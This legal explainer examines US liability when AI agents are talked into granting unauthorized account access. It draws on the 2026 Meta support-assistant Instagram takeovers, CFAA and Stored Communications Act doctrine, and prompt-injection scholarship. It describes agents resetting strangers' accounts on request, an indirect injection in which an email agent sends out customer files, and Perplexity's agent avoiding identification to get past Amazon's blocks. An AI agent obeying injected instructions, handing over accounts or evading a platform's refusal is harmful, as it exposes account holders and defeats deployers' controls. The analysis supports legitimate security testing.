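# Legal Responsibility When an AI Agent Is Persuaded to Grant Unauthorized Access

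## How an AI agent can be talked into opening an account, and who is involved

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can answer questions and take actions, such as resetting a password. Companies have begun to give agents jobs that call-centre staff used to do, such as letting customers back into their accounts, releasing records or sending refunds. Scammers have long talked call-centre staff into helping the wrong person, and they can do the same to an agent. When that happens, the person who persuaded the agent may have committed a crime, and the company using it may be liable to whoever lost an account, data or money. Neither is certain, partly because much of the relevant law predates the software.

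A well-documented example is a run of Instagram account takeovers in the spring of 2026. That March, Instagram's owner, Meta (2026), announced the worldwide rollout of a support assistant that, unlike a chatbot that only answers, would also act on requests. These actions included password resets, at first on Facebook and "in the future, on Instagram". Meta had also started to use the assistant, in select cases in the United States and Canada, to help people who could not log in to either service.

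### The Instagram takeovers

According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers said they had broken into prominent accounts by asking Meta's AI assistant to change the email addresses on them. Accounts hijacked around that time included those of the Obama White House (dormant since 2017), the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs (2026), who reports on computer crime, wrote that pro-Iranian images briefly appeared on the White House and Space Force accounts. The hackers also boasted of taking short account names with a resale value of more than $500,000. Meta confirmed the White House account hack but disputed that it was done this way, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

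The official figures come from the breach notices that US state laws generally require when outsiders get at residents' personal data. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine, with no breakdown by country. They date the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives an upper bound of 37 affected users in that state. The count covers users whose passwords someone reset through the tool, who had no second login step switched on, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered, though some of those supposed outsiders may have been the owners getting back in. SecurityWeek gave the same caution about the total of 20,225.

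The dates of the campaign are uncertain. Meta found the problem on 31 May, and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* dates the campaign from about 17 April until Meta secured the chatbot that week. But Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cited a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, which would have given Meta longer to notice it. The Next Web also relayed complaints from users who lost access on 2 June, a day after Meta announced a fix. These complaints may not mean the attacks continued, because Meta was by then forcing every potentially affected account through a security checkpoint, and some owners may have lost access for that reason.

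Anyone who got into an account might have been able to see its direct messages, the owner's date of birth and contact details, and any linked services. Meta told Nebraska it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had viewed. Meta disabled the tool the day it found the problem and cancelled the outstanding reset links. The Maine Attorney General's listing gives 19 June as the date Meta notified consumers and records no offer of identity theft protection.

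### What went wrong

Reporters and Meta give different explanations. In the press account, the assistant did what hackers asked. The Next Web reported that it attached the new address without requiring proof of ownership, where a human support agent would have checked. Meta wrote to Nebraska that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". By Meta's account, the system failed to compare the address the requester gave with the one on file, and so sent a reset link to an address it should have rejected.

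Both explanations could be honest. The hackers saw only a chat window, not the software behind it. Meta could examine the software, but one of its in-house lawyers wrote the letter to officials with the power to act against the company, and a coding mistake is less embarrassing to admit than an assistant that gives accounts to anyone who asks. Meta's promised remedy is consistent with its explanation, since the company undertook to repair the authentication check before relaunching the tool and proposed no change to the assistant itself.

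If the assistant "functioned as intended," then Meta designed it to pass on reset requests without first checking that the address belonged to the account, and relied on other software to reject improper requests.

The sources also disagree on whether the hackers got past two-factor authentication, an optional second login step such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that they bypassed it entirely. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* (2026) described takeovers that never triggered it, and CPO Magazine mentioned victims who reported the same. Meta, however, wrote that an intruder could log in only if the account holder had not turned on two-factor authentication.

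The better evidence supports Meta here. Krebs reported that the hackers said their method failed against protected accounts, and people showing off an exploit have little reason to understate it. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its story to say that hackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not got into them. This may explain the confusion, since an owner who received an unexpected reset message could easily conclude that the second step had failed. If the protected accounts were safe, fewer people suffered a loss, and Meta can argue that those who did could have protected themselves.

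### A broken rule, no rule, or a faulty check

The cause matters in law because very different failures can lie behind much the same conversation.

Suppose first that Meta had instructed the assistant never to change an address until the user proved ownership, and that somebody talked it into an exception. The agent has broken a rule. The manipulator (the person who persuades or tricks the agent) has got past a barrier the owner set up to keep strangers out, which helps a prosecutor. The deployer (the business that put the agent to work) can show that it forbade the act, but must explain why it trusted a rule that a conversation could undo. Schneier (2026) argued in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* that there are many tactics of this sort, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for the job. If that is right, a deployer that uses only written instructions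 is relying on a safeguard with a known weakness.

An agent may also break no rule, because nobody told it to ask for proof of ownership, and it does for a stranger what it would do for anyone. The stranger may still have committed fraud, since he posed as the owner. It is harder to argue that he broke through a barrier, because there was none at that point. If the deployer is at fault, the fault lies in the design, which let software reassign accounts without any conditions.

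The fault may instead lie in a check behind the agent. The agent passes the request to conventional software, which is supposed to compare two addresses but doesn't because of a bug. Meta gives this explanation. If it is right, the language model hardly matters, since an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent out the same link. The deployer set a rule in software that persuasion could not change, but failed to make it work. A claim against the deployer would concern the quality of its coding and testing, which courts have long experience judging, and would not need to establish anything about how easily an AI agent can be persuaded.

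None of the accounts above describes the hackers persuading the assistant to abandon an instruction. The takeovers therefore look like the second or third kind of failure, or both, in which case the agent had no rule of its own and the check behind it did not run. They are a weaker example of persuasion than the headlines suggest. The assistant's written instructions, the logs of what it passed to other systems and the code itself would show which kind of failure occurred, but account holders who sued would probably have to get them through a court.

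The same uncertainty explains why sources disagree about whether the Instagram method was prompt injection. Security researchers use that term for text that makes an agent follow a stranger's instructions. The injection is direct if the stranger types the text to the agent, and indirect if the stranger places it in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. IBTimes UK cited independent researchers who called the method a textbook case, but Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that it "hardly even qualifies". Willison seems to be right, because a support agent is meant to act on requests from people it has no prior reason to trust, and a plain request overrides nothing unless the deployer has given contrary instructions. The term is useful for describing a broken rule, but it does not by itself settle any legal question.

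### Whose agent it is, and who else is involved

Meta's assistant dealt with customers on the company's behalf. The manipulators contacted it directly, through a channel Meta had opened to people who had lost their passwords.

Other agents work for a single user, reading that person's mail, booking travel or paying bills. An outsider may misuse such an agent without contacting it directly, by leaving text where the agent will read it. The legal relationships are then different. The user both gave the agent its powers and suffers the loss, and the business that supplied the agent has a contract with that user. If the agent transfers money, the bank has received what looks like an instruction from its own customer.

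The deployer, in both situations, is the business or person that puts an agent to work and decides what it may do. Meta deployed its support assistant, and someone who connects an agent to their own inbox may also be a deployer. The model developer is the company that makes the underlying language model. Meta develops its own models, so it may have held both roles. A retailer or an airline is more likely to license a model from another company, and may hire a contractor to build the agent around it. That leaves three businesses, usually backed by insurers, to argue over who is responsible for a single loss.

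The account holder is the person whose account, data or money the agent opens to the manipulator. There may also be a relying third party, an innocent outsider who acts on what the agent said or granted. This could be a follower who sends money in response to a message from a hijacked account, or someone who buys a stolen account name in good faith.

The agent is not on the list because it owns nothing and no court can order it to pay. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs interviewed, compared AI bots with human support staff, whom tricksters can also persuade to let them into somebody else's account. The comparison describes the problem well, but the law treats the two differently. An employee is a person who can be deceived and who owes the employer a legal duty, and much of the law on fraud and employers' liability assumes that such a person is involved. When software takes the employee's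 place, some of those rules no longer have a person to apply to.

### Crime, tort, contract and regulation

Criminal law punishes offenders, and a public prosecutor normally brings the case. The prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, usually has to show what the accused knew or intended. The main US statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but whether it covers someone who only talked to an agent is contested. A conviction may do little for the account holder if the manipulator has no money or lives abroad.

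A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person (the claimant) can sue, usually for compensation. The claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. Negligence is the tort most likely to apply to a deployer. The claimant must show that the deployer owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone else or, sometimes, to prevent harm to them), failed to meet it, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. The claimant and the deployer need not have dealt with each other before.

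Contract law enforces promises. An account holder has usually accepted terms of service, in which the company may promise some level of security and very often limits what it will pay. Contract law also covers whether a refund or discount granted by an AI agent counts as the company's promise. The answer depends on agency law, the rules about when one person's acts bind another, called the principal.

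Regulators can act without a prosecutor or an injured claimant. The US Federal Trade Commission, a state attorney general or a European data protection authority, for example, can investigate a company under a statute and seek penalties or changes in its conduct, often without proving that any particular person lost money. Meta addressed its letter about the 37 Nebraska users to the consumer protection bureau of that state's attorney general.

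The same takeover can go through all four with a different outcome in each, so it helps to separate five questions. Is the manipulator liable to the state or to the victim? Is the deployer bound by what the agent granted, even though a stranger obtained it by a trick? Must the deployer compensate the account holder? Can a regulator act against the deployer? Who finally pays, once the deployer, the model developer, any contractor and their insurers have claimed against one another? A hacker who seized an Instagram account might be guilty of a crime while Meta owed its owner nothing. A regulator might also penalise Meta over accounts whose owners could never prove a financial loss, because nobody knows what the intruders read.

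## Whether persuading an agent is unauthorized access under United States law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get into a computer without permission. Someone who persuades an AI agent to open another person's account has no right to be there, but he can argue that he only asked and that the company's own software let him in. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and substantially amended it in 1986, so its drafters never had to consider that argument.

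### What the statute requires

*Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress, lists seven kinds of conduct that the CFAA prohibits (Berris, 2023). Three could cover an account takeover: obtaining information, committing fraud and causing damage. The table gives the elements of each, taken from the statutory text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Result |
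|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Access without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Intentional | Offender obtains information, including any from a "protected computer" |
| § 1030(a)(4) | The same, to a protected computer | Knowing, with intent to defraud | Access furthers the fraud and offender obtains something of value |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, information, code or command | Knowing as to the sending, intentional as to the damage | Damage to a protected computer |
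| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Access without authorization | Intentional as to the access, reckless as to the damage | Damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Access without authorization | Intentional as to the access | Damage and loss |

Most of these offences depend on authorization, which the statute does not define. It does define "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information the person is not entitled to obtain or alter in that way. For example, someone with an ordinary Instagram account may use Instagram's computers but may not read other people's messages there. The last two offences in the table apply only to access without authorization, so a registered user might not be guilty of them. "Damage" covers anything that corrupts data, software or a computer system, or reduces their availability. According to Justice Barrett (2021) in *Van Buren v. United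 States*, a protected computer includes at least every computer that connects to the internet, so few defendants will contest that element.

A first offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for private financial gain or to further another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Anyone who stole accounts to sell them would meet the financial-gain condition, whatever the information was worth. The fraud offence carries up to five years for a first conviction.

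Victims can also sue the violator within two years. In a takeover, the claimant will usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a one-year period, because the alternative grounds, such as physical injury or a threat to public health, seldom apply. A claimant who relies on this loss ground can recover only economic damages. "Loss" covers the reasonable cost of responding to the offence and restoring data, and revenue lost because service was interrupted. Barrett wrote that the definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

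An account holder whose messages a stranger has read may therefore have no loss that counts toward the $5,000 threshold, while a company investigating thousands of accounts would easily exceed it. Several people's losses can be combined to reach the threshold, but only the government may add losses from related attacks on other computers. The civil claim is also little use against the deployer, because the CFAA does not allow claims for negligent software design.

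### The conversation and the entry

A takeover like those on Instagram has two separate parts. A stranger first talks to an agent, then uses what the agent gave him, such as a reset link, to enter an account.

It is hard to call the conversation unauthorized. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a company copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, doubted in a preliminary ruling that opening a page available to everyone without a login could be access "without authorization." A support chat for people who have lost their passwords is similarly open. The company's terms may reserve the chat for genuine owners, but Kerr (2016), a law professor whose work on computer trespass courts often cite, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* that written terms do not control authorization. He compared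 them to the small print on a baseball ticket, which may change a spectator's right to sue the ballpark but does not make his entry a trespass.

Unlike an open chat window, the account has a password, and in Kerr's phrase "the world—minus one user—is blocked". Hardly anybody doubts that a stranger who guesses the password and goes in has broken the law. Going in with a link obtained by asking for it is closer to guessing the password than to using an open chat window.

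Some deceptions lack this second part. An agent may read out a customer's records in the chat or send money itself, so the manipulator never logs in to anything. The prosecutor then has only the conversation to rely on, and it matters a great deal whether persuasion by itself can be unauthorized access. The prosecutor must also show that the manipulator, rather than the agent, accessed the computer. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* bear on this separate difficulty.

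### The argument in four premises

The argument that it can be runs as follows:

1. The deployer had set a limit on what the agent would open.
2. The limit applied to the manipulator.
3. Persuasion got him past the limit without his meeting its condition.
4. He intended this.

If all four premises hold, he obtained something from a part of the computer that was closed to him, and did so on purpose. Any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

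### Whether a limit existed

*Van Buren* is the leading case on what counts as a limit. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but he knew that his department forbade personal use. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Barrett wrote that liability depends on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or part of it such as a file, folder or database. Van Buren could enter the database even though his purpose was corrupt.

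A Cato Institute commentary on the ruling noted that the Court, in footnote 8, left open whether only technological limits count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies do too.

Suppose a deployer has instructed its agent in writing never to change an email address until the user proves ownership. The instruction is part of the software's configuration and usually stops strangers. But it is also an English statement of what the company wants, and the agent can depart from it much as an employee can depart from a staff manual. A prosecutor would argue that the instruction is code, and a defence lawyer that it is policy. The prosecutor probably has the better argument, because Van Buren's department relied on him to obey its rule, whereas here the software refuses the stranger. But no decision settles the point, and a court wary of criminalizing conversation could side with the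 defence.

Kerr instead distinguished real barriers from "speed bumps". He counted as speed bumps such devices as hidden web addresses, limits on free articles, blocks on particular internet addresses and the distorted-letter puzzles (CAPTCHAs) meant to keep out automated programs. These slow visitors down, but the site remains open to anyone who takes the trouble. A real barrier requires authentication, so a visitor must show that he is a particular person with a right to enter. Kerr had once proposed a test based on getting round "code-based restrictions", but he abandoned it because it proved too vague to apply.

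By that standard, a working identity check is a barrier whether the deployer wrote it in English or in a programming language. An agent that nobody told to check anything is not a barrier. A check that exists but does not run, as in Meta's account of the Instagram takeovers, falls between these two cases. Kerr discussed *United States v. Steele*, in which a company forgot to change the password on an account that a departed employee had created for himself. The appeals court held that the company's neglect was not permission. But Steele knew that his rights had ended with his job, whereas a stranger whose first request succeeds may never learn that there was supposed to be a check.

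### Whether it applied to this person

Access to an account is limited to the account holder and people acting for them. The manipulator therefore needs permission, and the agent is the most obvious possible source.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Nosal* (2016), known as *Nosal II*. David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry to set up a competitor. After the firm cancelled the logins of former colleagues who were helping him, they got into its database with the login of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to lend it. The Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction, holding that the assistant could not authorize access for people whose access the firm had revoked. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, arguing that the majority's reasoning threatened to make criminals of ordinary people who share passwords.

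An agent that sends a stranger a reset link is in a similar position to the Korn/Ferry assistant. It can grant access, but the deployer has not authorized it to admit intruders. The manipulator's lawyer would answer that Korn/Ferry had expressly barred the people who borrowed the assistant's login, while the deployer had never dealt with the manipulator. The lawyer would add that lending logins was not part of the assistant's job, whereas the deployer set up the agent to give people access.

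That second answer is stronger, but its strength is limited because the job was to let owners in. Kerr's treatment of shared passwords also supports the prosecution. He discussed Brian Rich, who paid an employee of a LendingTree customer for the customer's login and used it for his own ends. Kerr thought Rich was in the same position as someone who had stolen the password, because he was acting neither as the customer nor on the customer's behalf.

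### Whether persuasion passed the limit without satisfying it

Courts have several tests for whether someone gained access in a way the owner did not allow. The oldest comes from *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread across the early internet by guessing passwords and exploiting bugs in other programs. The appeals court upheld his conviction partly because he had not used those programs "in any way related to their intended function". Kerr compared this to climbing in through a window, which everyone knows is there to admit light.

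The intended-function test from *Morris* is hard to apply to an agent that takes requests in ordinary language and is meant to grant the proper ones. If a reset agent's function is to let account owners back in, any stranger who persuades it to let him in has used it contrary to that function, but if its function is to act on users' requests, he has used it as intended and only the result is wrong. A prosecutor's argument from *Morris* is strongest when the manipulator has done something no honest customer would do, such as feeding the agent text designed to displace its instructions.

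The prosecution of John Kane and Andre Nestor is a reason not to treat every exploited flaw as a break-in. The two men discovered that a sequence of ordinary button presses made a video poker machine pay a past win at a higher stake. In 2011, federal prosecutors in Nevada charged them with fraud and with computer fraud under the CFAA, arguing that exploiting the bug exceeded their authorized access. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the CFAA charge, and prosecutors dropped it in 2013 before the trial judge had ruled. They later dropped the other charge as well. The case set no binding precedent, but it suggests a distinction from Morris, who got into other people's accounts, whereas Kane and Nestor used ordinary buttons on a machine that anyone could play. A manipulator who talks an agent into an undeserved refund seems closer to Kane and Nestor, while one who obtains somebody else's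 records seems closer to Morris.

*Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) deals with consent obtained by deceit. During a business dispute, a lawyer served the other side's internet provider with a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence) that asked for far more email than the rules permitted. The provider believed the subpoena was valid and gave the lawyer and her client access to messages, which they read. People whose messages they had read sued, and the Ninth Circuit held that the provider's consent was no defence.

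Judge Alex Kozinski borrowed the rule from the law of trespass to land, where consent given by mistake is invalid if the mistake concerns the essential nature of the intrusion, but remains valid if it concerns a side issue. A busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is therefore a trespasser, while a restaurant critic who poses as an ordinary diner is not. Identity seems essential to a password reset, because returning an account to its owner is quite different from giving it to a stranger. Kerr cited similar rulings on buildings, including an Illinois decision that a person who enters a home by trickery, intending to commit a crime, has no valid consent.

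*Theofel* has limits as a precedent here because its ruling on consent concerned a related statute, the Stored Communications Act, and the provider's decision-makers were human. False-pretences statutes and foreign courts have more directly addressed whether software can consent, or be deceived into consenting. A defendant might also argue that *Van Buren* has superseded *Theofel*, because asking what a deceived person would have agreed to looks like the inquiry into circumstances that the Supreme Court rejected. That argument goes too far, because Van Buren had a valid login and hid only his purpose, whereas someone who impersonates an account holder has no right of entry for any purpose.

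### Whether the manipulator intended it

Intent is usually the easiest premise to prove. Someone who asks for control of an Obama White House account knows it isn't his, and the hackers' boasts about the Instagram accounts would be useful evidence. Courts do not generally require intent to harm under § 1030(a)(2), though the fraud offence requires intent to defraud.

In harder cases, a widow may ask an agent to open her late husband's account, or an employee may ask for a file without knowing that it is restricted. If the agent agrees, either could reasonably suppose that the company has decided to allow it. Kerr thought the intent requirement matters most when users may not know the facts that make their access unauthorized, as in these cases. Sacharoff, another law professor, went further, arguing that courts have neglected the defendant's state of mind and that Congress should probably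 abolish the trespass offence.

Juries may be a poor safeguard, because if a judge tells jurors only that access without permission is a crime, they may convict people whom they would not think of as criminals. Kerr described a survey in which Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults to rate how authorized various computer uses were, on a scale from one to six. They gave an employee who checked the weather on a work computer for personal reasons only 2.32, yet 60 percent thought he deserved no punishment.

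### The debate on prompt injection

Scholars have argued about manipulated AI and the CFAA for some years, but mostly about users who get a chatbot to write something its developer has forbidden, such as malicious code. Some, but not all, of their arguments apply equally to an agent that is persuaded to let someone into an account.

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2019) considered hypothetical attacks on machine-learning systems, such as fooling a driverless car about its surroundings, and found it unclear whether the statute covered them. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argued more confidently that a developer's content restrictions are a code-based gate, and that a user who deliberately bypasses them accesses the computer without authorization. In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) described the offence as access in excess of authorization, because the user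 reaches parts of the AI that its developers had closed to him.

Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website expects a visitor to type, say, a name into a box, but the attacker types text that the database treats as a command, causing it to reveal or change records he should not be able to access. Kerr called such attacks "unauthorized and illegal", and Kilovaty would treat prompt injection the same way.

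It is doubtful that persuading a model to write forbidden text counts as unauthorized access. A rule against writing malicious code applies to everyone and authenticates nobody, so it looks like a speed bump on Kerr's test. The text also does not exist until the model writes it, so it is odd to say that the user entered an area containing it. Kilovaty answered that newly generated text is still information obtained from a computer, but that meets only one element of the offence. He also conceded that the line between barrier and speed bump is hard to apply to AI, and suggested that courts might look instead at the user's state of mind and the danger of the content.

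These weaknesses largely disappear when an agent grants access to an account. The records already exist and belong to somebody, and the limit on access depends on who the user is. The database analogy fits better here than in the setting for which Kilovaty proposed it, because the attacker obtains other people's stored data by getting text treated as a command. His suggestion about dangerous content does not apply, because the manipulator is not entitled to access anything in a stranger's account, even harmless holiday photographs.

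*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) sets out the contrary view that the CFAA applies only to hacking that obtains access a person does not already have. On that view, a user who is already allowed to question a model does not break into it by getting a different answer. This hardly helps an account thief, who obtained access they did not have.

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, is the most thorough analysis. They thought liability was clear if the attacker had no right to use the system, but uncertain if he was a permitted user, as members of the public are with most chatbots. The uncertainty arises because the *Van Buren* opinion supports two readings. Some passages equate access with entering an area. If entry is necessary, someone who types into a box he is allowed to use has not entered a forbidden area.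 Albert and colleagues compared him to a thief who tricks a person behind a closed door into telling him a secret. Elsewhere, the opinion covers anyone who obtains information from areas that are "off limits", which could include this user even if he never entered one.

This argument applies almost unchanged to AI agents, and it may decide the case when an agent reads out private records. It matters much less in a reset, where the attacker tricks the agent into giving him new credentials and then uses them to log in.

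The change of setting matters more for the damage offences, which Albert and colleagues also considered. They concluded that getting a model to reveal information does no damage in the statutory sense, because courts have generally held that disclosure alone does not impair data. But an account takeover often involves more than disclosure. If the manipulator changes the password and email address, the account holder loses access to their own messages and photographs, which looks like an impairment of availability. In *Pulte Homes*, an appeals court found damage where a union's mass calls and emails reduced a company's ability to use its phones and email. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires only a command that intentionally causes damage without authorization, not unauthorized access, so a prosecutor could avoid the argument about gates.

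One obstacle is that a request in plain English may not count as a "program, information, code, or command". Albert and colleagues thought it fell within the ordinary meaning of those words, but noted that the judge in *MBTA v. Anderson*, a dispute over a planned conference talk about free subway rides, had leaned towards a more technical reading. They also raised a First Amendment free-speech defence, which is more promising for someone who coaxed a chatbot into writing something than for someone who lied to get an account.

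Indirect injection is even harder to prosecute. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* observed that a person who hides text in their own web page or document never passes through a gate, while the agent that reads it is authorized to use the systems it then accesses. Albert and colleagues also doubted that liability would follow when an innocent user starts the agent.

Courts have not yet answered this question. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, a medical information company accused a competitor of using prompt injection to extract its AI system's confidential instructions. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, reported in July 2026 that OpenEvidence had dropped its trade-secret claim and rebuilt the case around unauthorized access and business torts, and that the dispute was on hold for mediation. Doximity had responded to the trade-secret claim by arguing that, on OpenEvidence's own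 account, anyone could get the same information by asking. Any defendant who used a public chat window will make a similar argument against a claim of unauthorized access.

### Four examples

Suppose a stranger asks a support agent to put a new email address on somebody's Instagram account, and the agent does so because nobody told it to check. A prosecution based on the conversation alone would be weak. The defence would point to *United States v. Auernheimer*, in which the defendant helped write a program that collected information from more than 100,000 unpublished AT&T web addresses. An appeals court reversed his conviction because the government had tried him in the wrong place, so it never decided whether the access was authorized. Kerr, who represented him, argued that it was authorized because AT&T required no authentication. The prosecutor's best reply is that Instagram does require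 authentication, even if the deployer's agent offered a way around it. A court that looked at the account as a whole could treat that requirement as a limit on access, though it would be punishing someone for accepting what the deployer's software offered to anyone.

Now suppose the agent asks whether the user owns the account, and a stranger falsely says yes. The lie strengthens the case under *Theofel* and makes intent easy to prove. Whether it defeats a barrier depends on what the agent required. A question that anyone can pass by saying yes resembles Kerr's hypothetical website, which requires a secret password but tells visitors that it is either "red" or "green". Kerr thought this example blurred the line between a barrier and a speed bump. If the agent instead asks for details that only the owner should know, and the stranger has found or guessed them, he is in much the same position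 as Morris, who guessed passwords.

In another version, the deployer has told the agent to insist on proof, and the stranger persuades it to ignore that instruction. This version is the true counterpart of SQL injection, and the nature of the message would itself suggest intent. The defence will argue that an instruction the agent can be talked out of is only a speed bump, but Kerr's distinction between speed bumps and barriers does not depend on strength. A weak password is still a barrier because it separates one user from everyone else, while a CAPTCHA is a speed bump because the site shows every visitor the answer. Schneier's complaint that nobody can block this whole class of tactics is therefore a better argument against the deployer than for the manipulator. It remains uncertain whether footnote 8 leaves room for written instructions to count as a gate at all.

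Finally, the stranger receives a reset link, sets a new password and logs in. The prosecution's case for this step is strong under almost any of the tests. Kerr wrote that someone who finds a lost house key may not use it, because the owner never gave him permission. He also wrote that a stranger who loads another person's login cookie (a stored code that keeps a user signed in) into his browser has in effect used their password. A reset link gives the stranger the same kind of access. He can say that the company sent it to him, but Rich could likewise say that an employee had given him the login. It also matters little which account of the Instagram takeovers is right, because the link opens the same locked account whether it was sent through a coding bug or by a persuaded agent. The CFAA also punishes attempts, which could cover resets aimed at accounts that a second login step protected.

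### The Stored Communications Act

A separate federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, protects the private messages that many accounts contain. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a facility that provides an electronic communication service, either without authorization or by exceeding it, and thereby obtain, alter or block access to a message in electronic storage. A hijacker who read an Instagram user's direct messages could have broken this law as well as the CFAA.

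The Stored Communications Act exempts conduct that the service provider has authorized, so a manipulator would argue that Meta authorized him through its assistant. In *Theofel*, too, the provider itself gave the defendants access to the messages, but the court disregarded its consent because they had obtained it by a false claim of legal right.

The Stored Communications Act may also serve an account holder better in a civil suit. It has no $5,000 threshold and provides for damages of at least $1,000, although some appeals courts award that minimum only to people who prove some actual damage. The claimant must show that the intruder obtained, altered or blocked messages, which may be difficult because Meta told Nebraska that it does not know what the intruders viewed. Courts also disagree about whether messages that the user has already opened are still in "electronic storage". The court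 in *Theofel* read that term broadly, and it also let people sue under the CFAA over data held on someone else's computer. An Instagram user would rely on the CFAA ruling, since Meta owns the servers.

### Security researchers and the charging policy

Testing agents for these weaknesses involves much the same acts as exploiting them. Good motives are no defence to § 1030(a)(2), because the offence requires only intentional unauthorized access. In 2024, 23 AI experts published a paper asking for legal protection for good-faith testing, and Albert and colleagues reported that more than 350 others had signed a letter in support. Companies have described deceptive prompting as hacking. For example, OpenAI told a court in its response to a copyright suit that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

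The Justice Department's policy on CFAA charges offers some protection. At the time of *Van Buren*, prosecutors had guidance that a case resting solely on a breach of website terms "may not be warranted", which Barrett pointed out was not a prohibition. In May 2022 the department adopted a firmer policy and told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning testing designed to avoid harm whose results serve mainly to improve security. For charges of exceeding authorized access, the policy required that computer code or configuration, not merely a contract or workplace policy, separate the closed area from the rest of the system. It listed user accounts as an example of such areas, so it clearly allowed charges for an account takeover. Whether an agent's written instructions count as "configuration" is again the question that footnote 8 of *Van Buren* left open.

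The policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that bring civil claims, and the department can withdraw it. Albert and colleagues therefore wanted Congress to narrow the statute and AI companies to promise voluntarily not to sue in the meantime. Researchers can avoid most of the legal risk by testing a support agent only on accounts whose holders have agreed, because on Kerr's view a person who enters an account on its holder's behalf has the holder's authorization. A researcher who opens a stranger's account to show that it is possible has committed the same act as the hijacker, and depends on the prosecutor not to bring charges.

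## Who accesses the computer when the agent carries out the act

In an indirect prompt injection, the manipulator may never connect to the computer that holds the data he wants. Suppose an employee uses an AI agent to read and answer her email, and a stranger sends her a message containing instructions for the agent. The agent reads it, opens her employer's customer files with her login and emails some of them to the stranger. The stranger has only sent an email, which anyone may do. The agent had valid credentials, and the employee didn't know what it was doing. The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization or in excess of it, and it is hard to say who did that here.

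The closest ruling from a federal appeals court is *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), a dispute about online shopping in which nobody had manipulated the agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can find and buy goods on Amazon. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

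Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. It repeated this after the release, tried to block the Assistant and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity chose not to label the Assistant's visits with a distinctive user-agent string (text that identifies a browser to a website), which would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

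On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. She found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. In her view, Amazon's customers could not authorize Perplexity to enter their accounts once Amazon had refused. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

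The appeal judges heard argument on 11 June. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August, the court set the injunction aside, holding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

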